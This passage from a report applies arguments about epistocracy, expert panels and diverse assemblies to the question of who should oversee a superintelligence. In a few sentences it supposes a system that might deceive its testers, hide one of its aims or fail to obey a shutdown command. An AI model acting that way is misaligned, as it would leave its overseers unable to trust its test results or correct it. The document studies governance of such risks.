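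She argues that independent experts would not rule arbitrarily, because they would follow the evidence without pressure from lobbyists or elections. This seems too hopeful, since experts have careers, budgets and former employers that could influence them. Even impartial officials may not prevent domination. Blunt describes a society that gives its black majority fewer rights under laws that everyone knows and officials enforce fairly. An admissions officer who turns away a black applicant there is only following the rules, yet the applicant is dominated, because others have fixed her place in society and she cannot contest it.

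Jeffrey takes seriously the related worry that citizens have little room to object to an institution if they ought to believe it and also have to obey it. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Liberia, health officials had the better evidence, but many people kept to their own burial and healing practices, and the official response suffered. She proposes that orders should offer people with different values a choice of options, each of which they can take without giving up their reasonable fundamental commitments. Telling religious families to evacuate or pay a fine would fail this test. A limit on each person's carbon emissions could pass if people could choose how to meet it.

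Some uses of a superintelligence could follow this rule. For example, one patient could accept a treatment the system had designed while another refused it. But nobody can limit the risk of a launch to the people who want one, because an extinction would also kill those who chose to wait. Jeffrey's method therefore fails to protect dissenters in the decision where they have the most to lose.

### What central banks can prove

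Independent central banks are the usual modern example of successful rule by experts. An elected government has a reason to cut interest rates before a vote, because lower rates create jobs first and raise prices later. Once people expect this, workers demand higher wages and firms raise prices in advance, and the country gets more inflation with no lasting gain in employment. A government can try to prevent this by giving control of interest rates to officials it cannot instruct.

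The early evidence for independent central banks looked impressive. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 developed countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged inflation of about 3 per cent a year. Spain, Italy and New Zealand, where banks were much less independent, averaged over 7 per cent. Alesina and Summers found no clear relation between independence and growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to lower inflation without reducing output or employment.

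But a correlation across 16 countries is weak evidence about causes. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that a powerful financial sector that dislikes inflation can bring about both an independent central bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (1997), found little sign that independence mattered once they allowed for other differences, such as openness to trade. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti reported in 1992 that legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. Inflation in developing countries was higher where central bank governors changed more often.

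The finding about governors gives some support for protecting experts from arbitrary dismissal, though high inflation may also cause governors to lose their jobs. At most, it supports secure terms of office. It is not evidence about a body that stays in power permanently, since a governor with a secure seven-year term still leaves when it ends.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may delegate to officials it cannot easily direct. The legislature must be able to state the goal clearly, the public's preferences about it must be reasonably stable, and there must be good reason to expect the officials' tools to work. The officials must not have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Elected politicians must also have trouble keeping a promise the public wants them to keep. Tucker puts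 great weight on this last condition, because a government that merely lacks expertise can hire advisers.

Some of this applies to overseeing a superintelligence. A government might promise never to launch an unsafe system, then waive the tests when a rival country came close to launching its own. Independent safety officials could help it keep that promise, much as a central bank helps it keep a promise of low inflation. But the other conditions would rule out letting those officials set the level of acceptable risk or choose the system's goals, which is a choice about values. Even delegating the safety judgement is doubtful, because nobody yet has good reason to be confident that tests would work on a system far more capable than its testers.

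Central banks also work within mandates that elected politicians can change. In Britain the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. New Zealand's parliament added employment to its central bank's objectives in 2018, and a new majority removed it in 2023. Central banking resembles a system that Blunt lists as a form of epistocracy, in which everybody votes on aims and experts choose the means. Central banking is still democratic by Jeffrey's stricter test, because the bank's power comes from elected officials.

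The European Central Bank comes closest to being irrevocable, because its mandate is in a treaty that member states can amend only by unanimous agreement, but national leaders still appoint its executive board for eight-year terms that cannot be renewed. The bankers in these studies could all eventually be replaced, and they worked under laws or treaties that governments could rewrite. Their record may therefore show that experts do better when politicians cannot interfere from month to month, but it is not evidence that they would do as well if politicians could never step in. The bankers were also judged on inflation figures, which are published every month. A bank that misses its target can correct its course, while the overseers of a superintelligence might have a perfect record until they made a fatal mistake.

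## Estlund's objection that knowledge does not confer authority

Plato thought that people who understand government should run it, and Mill thought they should at least have extra votes. David Estlund agrees with both that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that making better decisions gives anyone a right to rule.

### The expert/boss fallacy

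*The Right to a Competent Electorate* sets out three tenets that Estlund finds in arguments for epistocracy. The truth tenet holds that at least some political questions have correct answers. The knowledge tenet holds that some citizens know more of these answers than others. The authority tenet holds that greater knowledge justifies political authority over those who know less.

Many democrats attack one of the first two tenets, saying that politics is only a matter of preference or that everyone knows about as much as everyone else. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) finds both claims implausible. Anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust already thinks there is at least one truth about politics, and nearly everyone thinks some of their fellow citizens have terrible judgement. Both tenets look even more plausible when applied to overseeing a superintelligence. Either the system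 will obey a shutdown command or it won't, and an engineer who has studied such systems for years is more likely than a florist to know which.

Estlund rejects only the authority tenet. He calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund thinks expertise is a tempting but inadequate one.

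An epistocrat could answer that a patient who refuses surgery mostly harms himself, while a bad voter harms other people. That is true, and it explains why someone may need to interfere, but not why the expert should give the orders. An epidemiologist may be the first to see that a city needs a quarantine, but she can't close the roads unless the law gives her that power.

### Justifying power to people who disagree

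Estlund asks what would follow if one religion were true. Its clergy would know things about how to live that everyone else did not. If knowledge conferred authority, the clergy would be entitled to govern people who sincerely doubted the whole doctrine. Few people accept this conclusion, even among those who believe their own religion is true.

Estlund explains this with the qualified acceptability requirement, under which power needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he says we can ignore unqualified views, such as those of someone who rejects an arrangement because it fails to make him king or gives too much power to the fairies, or of people who think their race should rule the others. But a view can be mistaken and still be qualified. For example, an atheist may object to being governed by Catholic doctrine even if the doctrine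 is true.

The requirement therefore demands less than everyone's consent, which a single fanatic could withhold. Its main weakness is that Estlund gives no general rule for telling which views are qualified. The philosopher David Enoch complained that Estlund's judgements about this were ad hoc and that he had offered little positive argument for the requirement. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, largely conceded both points. His positive argument is that the requirement extends the idea of religious toleration, and he thinks people can judge particular cases without a general theory. This seems reasonable for clear cases, such as the Nazi and fairy examples, but it is less satisfying for borderline ones, and his argument against epistocracy depends on a borderline case.

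Estlund calls claims that some citizens are wiser than others "invidious comparisons" when they are used to justify unequal power. He thinks nearly all of them fail the requirement, because reasonable people disagree about what political wisdom is and who has it. Majority rule gives everyone an equal vote, so it doesn't depend on the claim that the losing side are worse judges. But people who fail a voter exam can ask "why them and not me?", and they are owed an answer that no qualified view could reject.

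Estlund does not think fairness alone can justify democracy. If it could, a country might as well choose between its candidates by tossing a coin, which would be cheaper and would give all citizens equal influence, since none of them would have any. People object to this because they expect voters to do better than a coin. His own defence of democracy therefore includes the modest claim that democratic decisions tend to be better than random ones. That claim also has to be acceptable to every qualified point of view.

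### The demographic objection

Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is a hard case for Estlund, because it seems unreasonable to deny that education helps people govern. Estlund also warns democrats against relying on their common reply that wide public discussion produces better decisions than a few wise people would reach alone, since a country could hold that discussion and then let only the wise vote. An oversight body that invited public comments but deliberated in private would be doing much the same.

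Estlund grants that nobody can reasonably deny that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely than a badly educated one, other things being equal. But where only some people are well educated, he thinks a reasonable person can deny that giving them more votes would improve government, because the educated may differ from everyone else in other ways that matter.

Suppose the people who sought an education were more racist than the rest and stayed that way after graduating. Their prejudice could cancel the benefit of what they had learned. Estlund calls this the demographic objection. It applies even to people who sincerely pursue the common good, since they can still misjudge it because of their race, class or sex.

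One remedy is to adjust the votes so that educated women, poor people and minorities count in proportion to their numbers in the population. Estlund replies that other biases might remain, including some that no survey could detect and some that nobody has thought of. He admits that he has no further argument for this reply. His main reason for treating conjecture as grounds for an objection is that we would otherwise have no good objection to a literacy test for voters that had no measurable effect on the racial balance of the electorate. A reader who objects to such a test on other grounds, for example because it insults the people who fail, has little reason to accept this reasoning.

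### Nine experts with the same blind spot

How much damage could a shared bias do? The numbers below are invented, and the arithmetic is this report's own.

Suppose nine experts vote on whether a system is safe. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right about 98 per cent of the time, because the panel fails only when at least five members are wrong.

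Now suppose that 15 per cent of cases involve a kind of flaw that the experts' training never covered, and that all nine miss it every time. In the remaining cases each expert is right about 94 per cent of the time, so each one's overall record is still 80 per cent. The majority almost never errs in those cases but always errs in the 15 per cent, so it is right about 85 per cent of the time and fails about seven times as often as before. Nobody could detect this by checking the members' records one at a time, and adding another ninety experts with the same training would not help.

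A panel of 101 people who are each right only 60 per cent of the time, again independently, also reaches about 98 per cent. The support this gives to relying on ordinary citizens depends on their independence, which is doubtful. They may watch the same news, trust the same public figures and find the same confident machine reassuring. If 15 per cent of cases fooled all 101 of them, and each was still right 60 per cent of the time overall, their majority would also be right only about 85 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent figure may also be too high. If each person were right only 40 per cent of the time on a technical question, an independent panel of the same size would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

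### How a fair test can select for bias

Ingham and Wiens show in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that selecting people for competence can produce a panel with a shared bias, even when the test is honest and the knowledge it measures is useful. This can happen without bad luck or a prejudiced selection committee.

They compare the problem to statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins don't necessarily have less heart disease than people who don't, since they usually start taking them because their risk is high. Similarly, political knowledge might improve everyone's judgement, but the people who have it might still judge worse than those who lack it if whatever led them to acquire it also made them worse judges in some other way.

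For example, in a hypothetical town of 1,000 voters, 900 have no strong loyalties and pick the better candidate 60 per cent of the time without studying. The other 100 are committed partisans, who pick the better candidate 40 per cent of the time without studying. Studying raises anyone's chances by ten percentage points, but only the partisans enjoy politics enough to do it. An exam on the candidates would then select the 100 partisans, who are right half the time after studying, and exclude the 900 others, who are right 60 per cent of the time. If the exam persuaded more than 100 of the others to study and pass, the people who passed would be better judges, on average, than those who didn't.

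Ingham and Wiens say that opportunities to learn can have the same effect as motives. Suppose that members of a racial majority are more likely to go to university, and that one party has a history of stirring up racial hatred. Minority voters distrust that party and vote against it, which happens to be the right choice in this election for reasons unconnected with the party's past. The less educated group would then vote better even if no graduate was prejudiced.

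They conclude that we have no reason to expect voters who pass a competence test to choose better than voters in general, though they do not claim that such voters would choose worse. This may go a little too far. If knowledge helps, and nobody can say whether the traits that come with it help or hurt, the knowledge is still some reason to prefer the people who have it. But it is a weak reason, and probably not enough to justify taking away anyone's vote.

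Ingham and Wiens also explain why their argument does not count against every panel of experts. Engineers who choose between two designs for a bridge may well differ from the general public in income, sex and political views, but this is unlikely to affect which design they think will stand up. If some of them have a financial interest in one design, the organisers can ask them to declare it or leave the panel. The objection applies only where the traits that come with expertise also affect the decision, which happens much more often in politics than in engineering.

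### Replies from defenders of epistocracy

Brennan answers two versions of the demographic objection in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018). The first is that it is inherently unfair for advantaged groups to have more than their share of power. He replies that a concern for fair procedures doesn't lead to equal votes for everybody, which is close to Estlund's own point about the coin. The second is that unequal power will lead to policies that help the advantaged and hurt people who are already badly off. Brennan replies that this depends on doubtful factual assumptions. According to Ingham and Wiens, his main evidence is that voters mostly do not vote selfishly.

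That evidence helps answer a charge of selfishness, but people can be unselfish and still share a mistaken idea of what is good for everyone. A panel whose members sincerely believed that a fast launch would save millions of lives might do as much harm as one whose members wanted to get rich.

Brennan also argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection, and Ingham and Wiens examine the two he favours for this purpose. Government by simulated oracle corrects for traits that statisticians can record, such as race and income, but not for ambition or partisan zeal. The enfranchisement lottery escapes the objection if everyone in the random sample takes the training and then votes, but Brennan's version also requires people to pass a test afterwards, which reintroduces selection. This suggests that, for an oversight body, training a random group of citizens and seating all of them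 would be safer than seating only those who do best in the training.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that Estlund overlooks some plausible forms of epistocracy and so has not ruled them all out. But he offers a different reason to doubt that expertise confers authority. The available options may depend on who is choosing. Suppose experts would pick the best of three policies worth 40, 50 and 60 points, while the public would pick the middle one of three worth 50, 70 and 90. The public chooses less well but still gets a policy worth ten points more. To apply this to Mill's plural voting, we would have to ask which candidates would stand if graduates had extra votes, as well as how wisely graduates vote. Similarly, other countries might admit inspectors from an oversight body that answered to the public but refuse them from a more expert, closed one, which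 would then have fewer ways to keep people safe.

Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, makes the most serious complaint, that Estlund's standard would rule out every form of government. He proposes that no objection of this kind can be sound if it would defeat all plausible regimes, and tries to show that the demographic objection would defeat democracy. He grants for the sake of argument that large numbers of voters tend to get things right, but argues that a reasonable person could think voters' biases outweigh this advantage. The economist Bryan Caplan has found that the American public underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too gloomy about the economy. Other researchers found that racism lost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008.

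Mulligan also argues that if an unspecified suspicion of bias is enough to defeat epistocracy, no evidence could ever dispel that suspicion. He wants a stricter definition of a reasonable objection that requires the objector to have at least some evidence.

Estlund has an answer to the charge that he treats the two systems unequally. An epistocrat has to defend the claim that a particular group is superior, while a democrat only has to defend the claim that voting beats chance. But the democrat's claim may also be open to reasonable doubt, and in *Reply to Commentators* Estlund says he isn't sure whether it is. He also has in mind a somewhat idealised democracy, in which voters care more about the common good than they do now. Mulligan therefore seems right that the standard of evidence is too low, although he hasn't shown that democracy needs as much justification as epistocracy.

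Ingham and Wiens's sceptical argument raises a related problem for democrats, because it also applies to many democratic reforms. Giving young voters more weight might improve decisions about the distant future, since they will live to see more of it, or worsen them, since they have less experience. If nobody can tell whether such traits help or hurt overall, the argument tends to favour the existing arrangement, which for frontier AI in late 2026 is mostly decisions by company leaders. Doubts about the competence of experts therefore don't show that the public would decide better. Estlund offers democrats a stronger complaint, that the people now deciding have not justified their power to those who must live with the results.

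### How large does the gap in competence have to be?

Estlund (2019) later took up a harder version of the challenge in a draft paper, *Epistocratic Paternalism*, which asks whether equality would still matter more if we knew that some people would decide much better than everyone else. He admits that democracy does not free anybody from other people's power, because each citizen is subject to all the rest. Democracy is distinctive because this subjection is symmetrical, so nobody has legal power over another person that the other person lacks over them. He considers whether people have a right against asymmetrical subjection.

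Asymmetry can take two forms: some people have more power over the laws than others, as under plural voting, or some are less subject to the laws, as when a king is above them. A closed oversight body would create the first kind between its nine members and eight billion other people. It would also create the second kind if the members could exempt themselves from their own decisions, for instance by taking the system's best medicines before anyone else.

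Estlund compares this right to the right against paternalism, which is the right not to have others interfere with your choices for your own good. But we may stop a small child from making a serious mistake if the child is below some threshold of competence and our interference would avoid the mistake. Estlund calls this a competence gap. Being able to choose slightly better than someone isn't enough, since that would entitle your cleverest friend to run your life. Estlund asks why a similar gap should not sometimes justify epistocracy. Every democracy already denies children the vote, apparently because of such a gap.

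Estlund sees considerations on both sides. A vote affects other people, so the claim to have one is weaker than the claim to run your own life. But a democracy that bans a dangerous drug for everybody's good doesn't put one class of citizens permanently above another, so the right against asymmetrical subjection might allow fewer exceptions than the right against paternalism. He doesn't settle the matter, and argues only that defenders of democracy have to answer the challenge rather than simply announce that everyone has a right to an equal say.

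Engineers are plainly much better than the general public at reading safety tests. But the exception also requires that the people who take over be able to avoid the serious mistakes. It is doubtful that anyone could do this with a system that was much cleverer than they were and was trying to deceive them. A ten-year-old knows far more than a four-year-old, but we don't leave the ten-year-old in charge of the house for a month. The engineers might likewise be far ahead of everybody else and still not be good enough for their lead to justify giving them power.

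### When an error could kill everyone

Estlund challenges his own requirement in the same way. He asks why it is so important to satisfy every qualified view, when many of them are mistaken, if this means giving up much better and more just decisions. He thinks an absolute requirement of democracy sounds implausible once we imagine democracy performing disastrously. As Christopher Jay explains, Estlund's account of democracy already addresses catastrophes such as war, famine, epidemic and genocide. Human extinction would be worse than any of these.

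Suppose a closed panel could reduce the chance that a launch kills everyone from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation. It would be hard to tell those people that their equal standing mattered more, and Brennan would say that overriding the requirement is the lesser injustice. It seems that stakes this high could outweigh the requirement if we knew that the panel was better.

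We would have to know that the panel is reliable, and the demographic objection gives us a reason to doubt that we do. Higher stakes increase the harm done by trusting a bad panel as well as by ignoring a good one. In the earlier example, anyone who assumed independence would think that the nine experts failed 2 per cent of the time, when they actually failed 15 per cent of the time. An argument from extinction that relied on the 2 per cent figure would lead people to hand over power when they should not.

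The requirement may also be easier to meet for some powers than for others. Hardly any reasonable person would object to someone halting a system that was about to kill everyone. A small panel that could only stop the system, and only for a limited time, would therefore be much easier to justify than one that could launch it or choose its goals. Some people would still object because a shutdown can also cause deaths, and their objection is a reason for the power to lapse unless someone else renews it.

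Estlund says that when nobody can justify a relation of rule, the default is that it should not exist. Mulligan replies that the default would then be anarchy, not democracy. This is a problem for a theory of government, because a country cannot go without government for long, but it is less of a problem for a superintelligence that nobody has built yet. If no group can justify imposing the risk on everybody else, the default is to leave the system off. This answer works only early on, because doing nothing also becomes dangerous once people depend on the system or a hostile rival is about to launch its own.

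### Overseers from a few laboratories

The demographic objection seems to fit AI laboratories fairly well, though this is an inference, since none of these authors discusses them. If an oversight body required hands-on knowledge of the most capable systems, most of its candidates would have worked for a handful of companies, because almost nobody can get that experience elsewhere. Many would have studied the same subjects, learned the same testing methods and held shares in a former employer.

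The motives of the people who develop superintelligence might matter more than their financial interests. Someone who thinks building it is reckless is less likely to apply for a job doing so, and less likely to stay in one. The people who gain the most knowledge will therefore tend to be those who already thought the project was worth the risk, much as the people who study the candidates in the invented town tend to be partisans. The developers' expertise may be real and useful, but a test for it would also select for that opinion. Asking them to sell their shares would deal with the conflict of interest but wouldn't change the opinion.

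The bias could also run the other way. Some people join laboratories because the technology frightens them, and a panel of safety researchers might be too quick to block a harmless system. Under Estlund's requirement, an objector does not need to know which way the panel is biased. A farmer in Kenya could reasonably say that nine people from the same few companies probably share an outlook he doesn't, and that they are about to decide how much risk his children should bear.

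The objection is much weaker if the panel only checks whether a shutdown mechanism works, because that task resembles the bridge case and a member's views about progress are unlikely to affect the answer. The objection gets stronger as the panel's job widens. For example, whether test results are good enough to go ahead depends partly on how badly someone wants to go ahead. Even on the narrow question, the members could all have learned the same testing method and so miss the same faults, which is why at least some of them should have trained outside the laboratories.

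## Landemore's argument that a diverse public decides better than experts

Estlund grants that some people judge political questions better than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule. The political theorist Hélène Landemore also accepts that an expert may know more than an ordinary citizen, but she argues that a large and inclusive group will usually decide better than any group of experts picked from it. If she is right, even someone who cares only about results should not leave decisions to a closed body of experts.

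Landemore argues at length in her book *Democratic Reason* (2012) that a diverse public decides better than experts. In a shorter essay, *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she says that a group's intelligence depends on its members' ability and on their cognitive diversity, meaning the differences in how they represent and approach a problem. This diversity is a property of the group, so no single member can have it, however clever.

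Landemore's favourite illustration is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which eleven of twelve jurors start out ready to convict. *Democratic Reason* (Landemore 2009), a conference paper with the same title as her later book, describes how they change their minds. A juror who grew up in a slum points out that nobody uses a switchblade the way the others had assumed. The jurors work out that a key witness is short-sighted and had taken off her glasses out of vanity before testifying. Each fact prompts new questions, and in the end all twelve vote to acquit. The film shows how people who are individually wrong could correct one another, but it doesn't prove that they would, because a screenwriter made sure that the doubts were sound.

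Landemore thinks the easiest way to make a group more diverse is to add people to it, even if this lowers the average ability a little. Picking the "best and brightest" tends to make a group less diverse, because people with the same training often think alike. She argues that choosing experts from many different fields works only if we know in advance what kind of expertise politics will require. She cites the sophist Protagoras, who observed that the Athenians listened only to engineers when building a warship but let anyone speak about the public good.

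### How a weaker searcher can help a stronger one

Landemore's main support comes from the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, who modelled people as rules for searching through possible solutions. The table adapts a small example from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023). The example has four designs, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and each rule either moves to a better design or stays where it is.

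| Starting design | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25 points) | moves to B | stays at A | moves to B |
| B (50 points) | stays at B | moves to C | stays at B |
| C (75 points) | moves to D | stays at C | stays at C |
| D (100 points) | stays at D | stays at D | stays at D |
| Average result | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Rule 1 is the best on average, but if it starts at A, it moves to B and gets stuck. A second copy of Rule 1 gets stuck there too, so the pair finishes with 50 points. If Rule 2, which is worse on average, replaces the second copy, Rule 1 moves from A to B, Rule 2 from B to C, and Rule 1 from C to D, the best design. Even the two weaker rules together average 81.25 points over the four starting designs, while two copies of the best rule still average 75.

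A new member who differs from the others helps only by making progress where the others get stuck. Rule 3 differs from Rule 1, but adding it to Rule 1 improves nothing, because both get stuck at B.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, tested the idea in a computer simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated agent searched for high values using a list of three jumps of between 1 and 12 steps. For example, an agent at point 194 with the list 1, 4, 11 would first check point 195 and move there if its value was higher. It would then try a jump of four steps, then eleven, then one again, and stop when none of the three reached a higher value.

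There were 1,320 possible agents of this kind. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Members took turns, each starting where the previous one had stopped, until nobody could find an improvement. Over 50 trials the best agents averaged 92.56 and the random agents 94.53. When jumps could be up to 20 steps long, the best agents averaged 93.52 and the random agents 96.08. The best agents tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck at the same points.

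They also proved a theorem meant to explain this result. It assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent can always find the best solution, that some agent can improve any solution that isn't the best, and that one agent performs better on average than any other. Under these conditions, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn team will beat a team of the best performers from a larger random draw.

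### What the mathematics proves

The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks the theorem is trivial, and in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) she explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for a kind of agent, and number 1 is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce every number at least once, so the "random" team contains every kind of agent and, by assumption, always finds the best solution. In 10,000 throws, number 1 will come up far more than fifty times, so the team of the "fifty best" consists of fifty copies of number 1. Copies add nothing to one another in this model, and number 1 by assumption sometimes fails, so the random team does better.

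The proof therefore compares everybody, including the best agent, with the best agent alone. Real experts aren't copies of one another. Thompson says that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people would probably divide up the work. She also found an error in the published theorem, which can fail when two solutions have the same value.

The theorem does not explain the simulation either, because the simulation breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. If agents can see at most 20 steps ahead, every agent gets stuck at the second-best point unless the best point lies within the next 20 steps. With 2,000 points, the chance of that is about 1 per cent.

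Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but argued that randomness explained it better than diversity did. Teams she built to have the highest possible diversity score did worse than a typical random team. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the result. His side's argument seems stronger, because the score measures diversity poorly. It counts the jump lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both try the same three distances. A team could get the top score and still leave out many distances that a random team would cover.

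Later replications have not settled how far the result extends. Wallrich (2022), in *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*, qualifies the result as holding "most of the time". *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

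Landemore uses a second result for voting, in which members pool their judgements. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread (the variance) of their guesses. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 10 per cent, and two people guess 6 and 12. Their average is 9, so the group misses by one point, although its members miss by four and two. Landemore infers that an extra unit of diversity reduces the group's error as much as an extra unit of ability. Romaniega objects that one can't usually change the spread while holding individual errors fixed. If the second person guesses 20 instead, the spread grows, but so does that person's error, and the group's average of 13 misses by three points.

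None of this refutes the point in the table that able people with the same habits can get stuck where someone less able would not. But that point isn't a mathematical proof that the public decides better than experts.

### From search rules to citizens

The agents in the simulation were nearly equal in ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best agent scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3. Choosing a team at random therefore made it more diverse while barely lowering its members' average ability. An engineer and a florist surely differ much more in their ability to interpret a safety test.

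Berger, Singer and colleagues argue in *Diversity and Democracy* that the best agents were not experts in any ordinary sense. The values around the circle were random, so there was no pattern to learn, and an agent came out on top because its jumps happened to suit that particular circle. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* traces the original result to this random landscape. Most real problems have some structure, and expertise consists largely in knowing it. A doctor who has seen a thousand cases of pneumonia, for example, has learned something that helps with the next one.

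Ancell (2016) argues in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* that Hong and Page's results count against Landemore, because they suggest that some non-democratic systems would decide better than democracy. One such system might be a large panel drawn by lot from everyone who passes a competence test, which could be very diverse while leaving out the people least able to help.

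Brennan objects that diversity does not require including everyone. If 95 per cent of people passed a voting exam, a country of 100 million would still have 95 million voters, and the other five million would be unlikely to have a way of thinking that none of those voters shared. Romaniega thinks Landemore's argument, once corrected, supports a minimum standard of ability, which is a version of epistocracy.

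Landemore answered Brennan in their co-written book *Debating Democracy* (2021) by asking what excluding uninformed people would achieve. She expects discussion to filter out bad ideas, so that one more uninformed voice "will not pollute the outcome but will at most delay" it. This is true of the agents in the table because they never accept a worse design, but real committees sometimes do. A confident speaker with a bad argument can talk a group out of a good decision, particularly when the other members can't check the claims. Filtering works when most members can recognise a better answer once they hear it, as the jurors could with the switchblade.

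### When members want different things

Every agent in the model also ranks the solutions the same way. In politics people want different things, which can stop the search early. Suppose the two people using Rules 1 and 2 have moved from A to B, but the first person thinks C is worse than B, perhaps because C is cheaper but puts more people out of work. They can't agree to move to C, so they never reach D, which both might have preferred to B.

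If discussion is likely to stop early, experts benefit in two ways. The quality of each member's first proposals matters more, and experts will often start with better ones. A small group with the same training may also share more values, so its members may be able to continue the discussion for longer. But agreement among experts is a doubtful advantage if everyone else disagrees with them about what counts as a good result.

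The political scientist Paul Quirk accused Landemore of assuming disagreement away. She denies this, saying she adds a majority vote because discussion takes time and rarely ends in unanimity. Romaniega replies that this is inconsistent with the theorem, in which the diverse group beats the best agent precisely by always reaching the right answer together. A vote also can't show which values were right. Landemore's claim that the many decide *better* therefore needs a standard of a good decision that doesn't depend on who is judging. Such a standard is easy to find for avoiding famine or extinction, but much harder to find for choosing between a longer life for the old and cheaper housing for the young.

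### Assemblies chosen by lot

Landemore accepts that deliberation breaks down in very large groups. She therefore wants representatives, but prefers to choose them by lottery because elections favour certain kinds of people, while a random draw tends to preserve the population's diversity. She suggested this in her 2012 essay. By 2021, in a chapter that Romaniega quotes, she listed replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones among the reforms her argument points to.

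A few hundred people would be enough for most purposes. If one person in a hundred has some experience that the body needs, a random group of 12 has an 11 per cent chance of including at least one such person, while a random group of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. Going from 300 to the whole population would add little. The same arithmetic also supports Brennan's case, since excluding most people reduces diversity very little, provided the draw is fair.

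One worry is that amateurs would be running an increasingly complicated world. Equality by Lot (2021), a blog about selecting officials by lottery, describes two answers in Landemore's later work, that the assembly can take advice from experts and that its diversity makes it competent as a group. The blog notes that the first answer gets only a paragraph. It deserves more, because the people who choose and brief the advisers could have great influence over an assembly that can't check the advice.

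Choosing an assembly by lottery also differs from democratic control as defined earlier. Each member of the public would have a chance of being drawn, but the public could not vote out an assembly that performed badly. Short fixed terms would limit the harm it could do, and an elected legislature could set its mandate.

### Which oversight decisions suit a diverse group

Landemore was writing about legislatures and electorates. Applying her argument to the overseers of a superintelligence is this report's inference, and the argument fits some of their decisions much better than others.

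The argument fits best when the task is to foresee harm. Suppose the system proposes to take over a country's freight network, and the overseers ask what could go wrong. A pharmacist might ask about insulin that has to stay cold, a prison guard about food deliveries, and someone from a small island about the weekly ferry. The other members can see the point as soon as they hear it, and a useless question takes only a few minutes. Nobody could list all the relevant jobs and places beforehand, which is a good reason to choose some members at random.

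*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* defends the principle that discussions of people's interests ought to include them. This is more modest than claiming that people are the best judges of their own interests, and it is enough for the argument to work. The paper also warns that formally excluding people as incompetent would lead others to discount what they say. A panel of experts that merely consulted the public might therefore be slow to believe a warning from people it had declared unqualified to judge.

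The argument applies to only part of the decision about acceptable risk. A diverse group will probably think of more consequences and more options, such as starting the system with fewer powers or waiting another year. It may also estimate some consequences better, such as how long a city could cope without the system. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups had to estimate a quantity. But after the estimates are made, whether to accept the risk is a value judgement that no search rule can settle. The case for giving the public a say at that stage rests on fairness to the people who would bear the risk.

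Choosing successors partly means predicting who will use power well. One member might look at candidates' financial ties, another at whether they have ever admitted a mistake, and a third at how they treated junior staff. People who look at different things tend to make different errors, which can offset one another when the members vote. Landemore makes the same point about voters who judge a presidential candidate on different issues.

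The argument fails when the public has to interpret a technical safety result. Suppose a test suggests that the system is hiding one of its aims, but some specialists think the result comes from a flaw in the test. Most members of the public could not tell which side had the better argument, so discussion could not filter out the weaker one. They might side with whoever spoke more clearly, or with the system itself. The same simulation study reports that ability usually mattered more than diversity in hard technical or mathematical problems. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group size, found that large groups may not be better for complex problems when it is hard to show that an answer is correct.

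Landemore would include everyone because no one knows which problems a government will face, so no one can say who will be useful. This reason is also much weaker for a safety panel, which already knows much of what it will have to do. Its work is closer to Protagoras's example of building a warship than to deciding what is in the public good.

An emergency shutdown leaves little time for discussion. A diverse assembly could do more good beforehand, by helping to decide what should trigger a shutdown and which hospitals or water plants would then need another source of support.

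### Would a diverse panel of experts be enough?

A larger and more varied panel of experts would probably make the safety judgement better. Hong and Page say that an ideal group would be both able and diverse. In their simulation, enlarging the teams from ten to twenty agents roughly halved the random team's lead over the top performers, from 1.97 points to 0.94, because the larger team of top performers was less uniform. We can't predict from these figures how a real panel would behave, but the reason behind them is plausible. Twenty specialists who include cryptographers, aircraft accident investigators, weapons inspectors and well-informed critics of the laboratories should share fewer blind spots than nine people from the same few companies.

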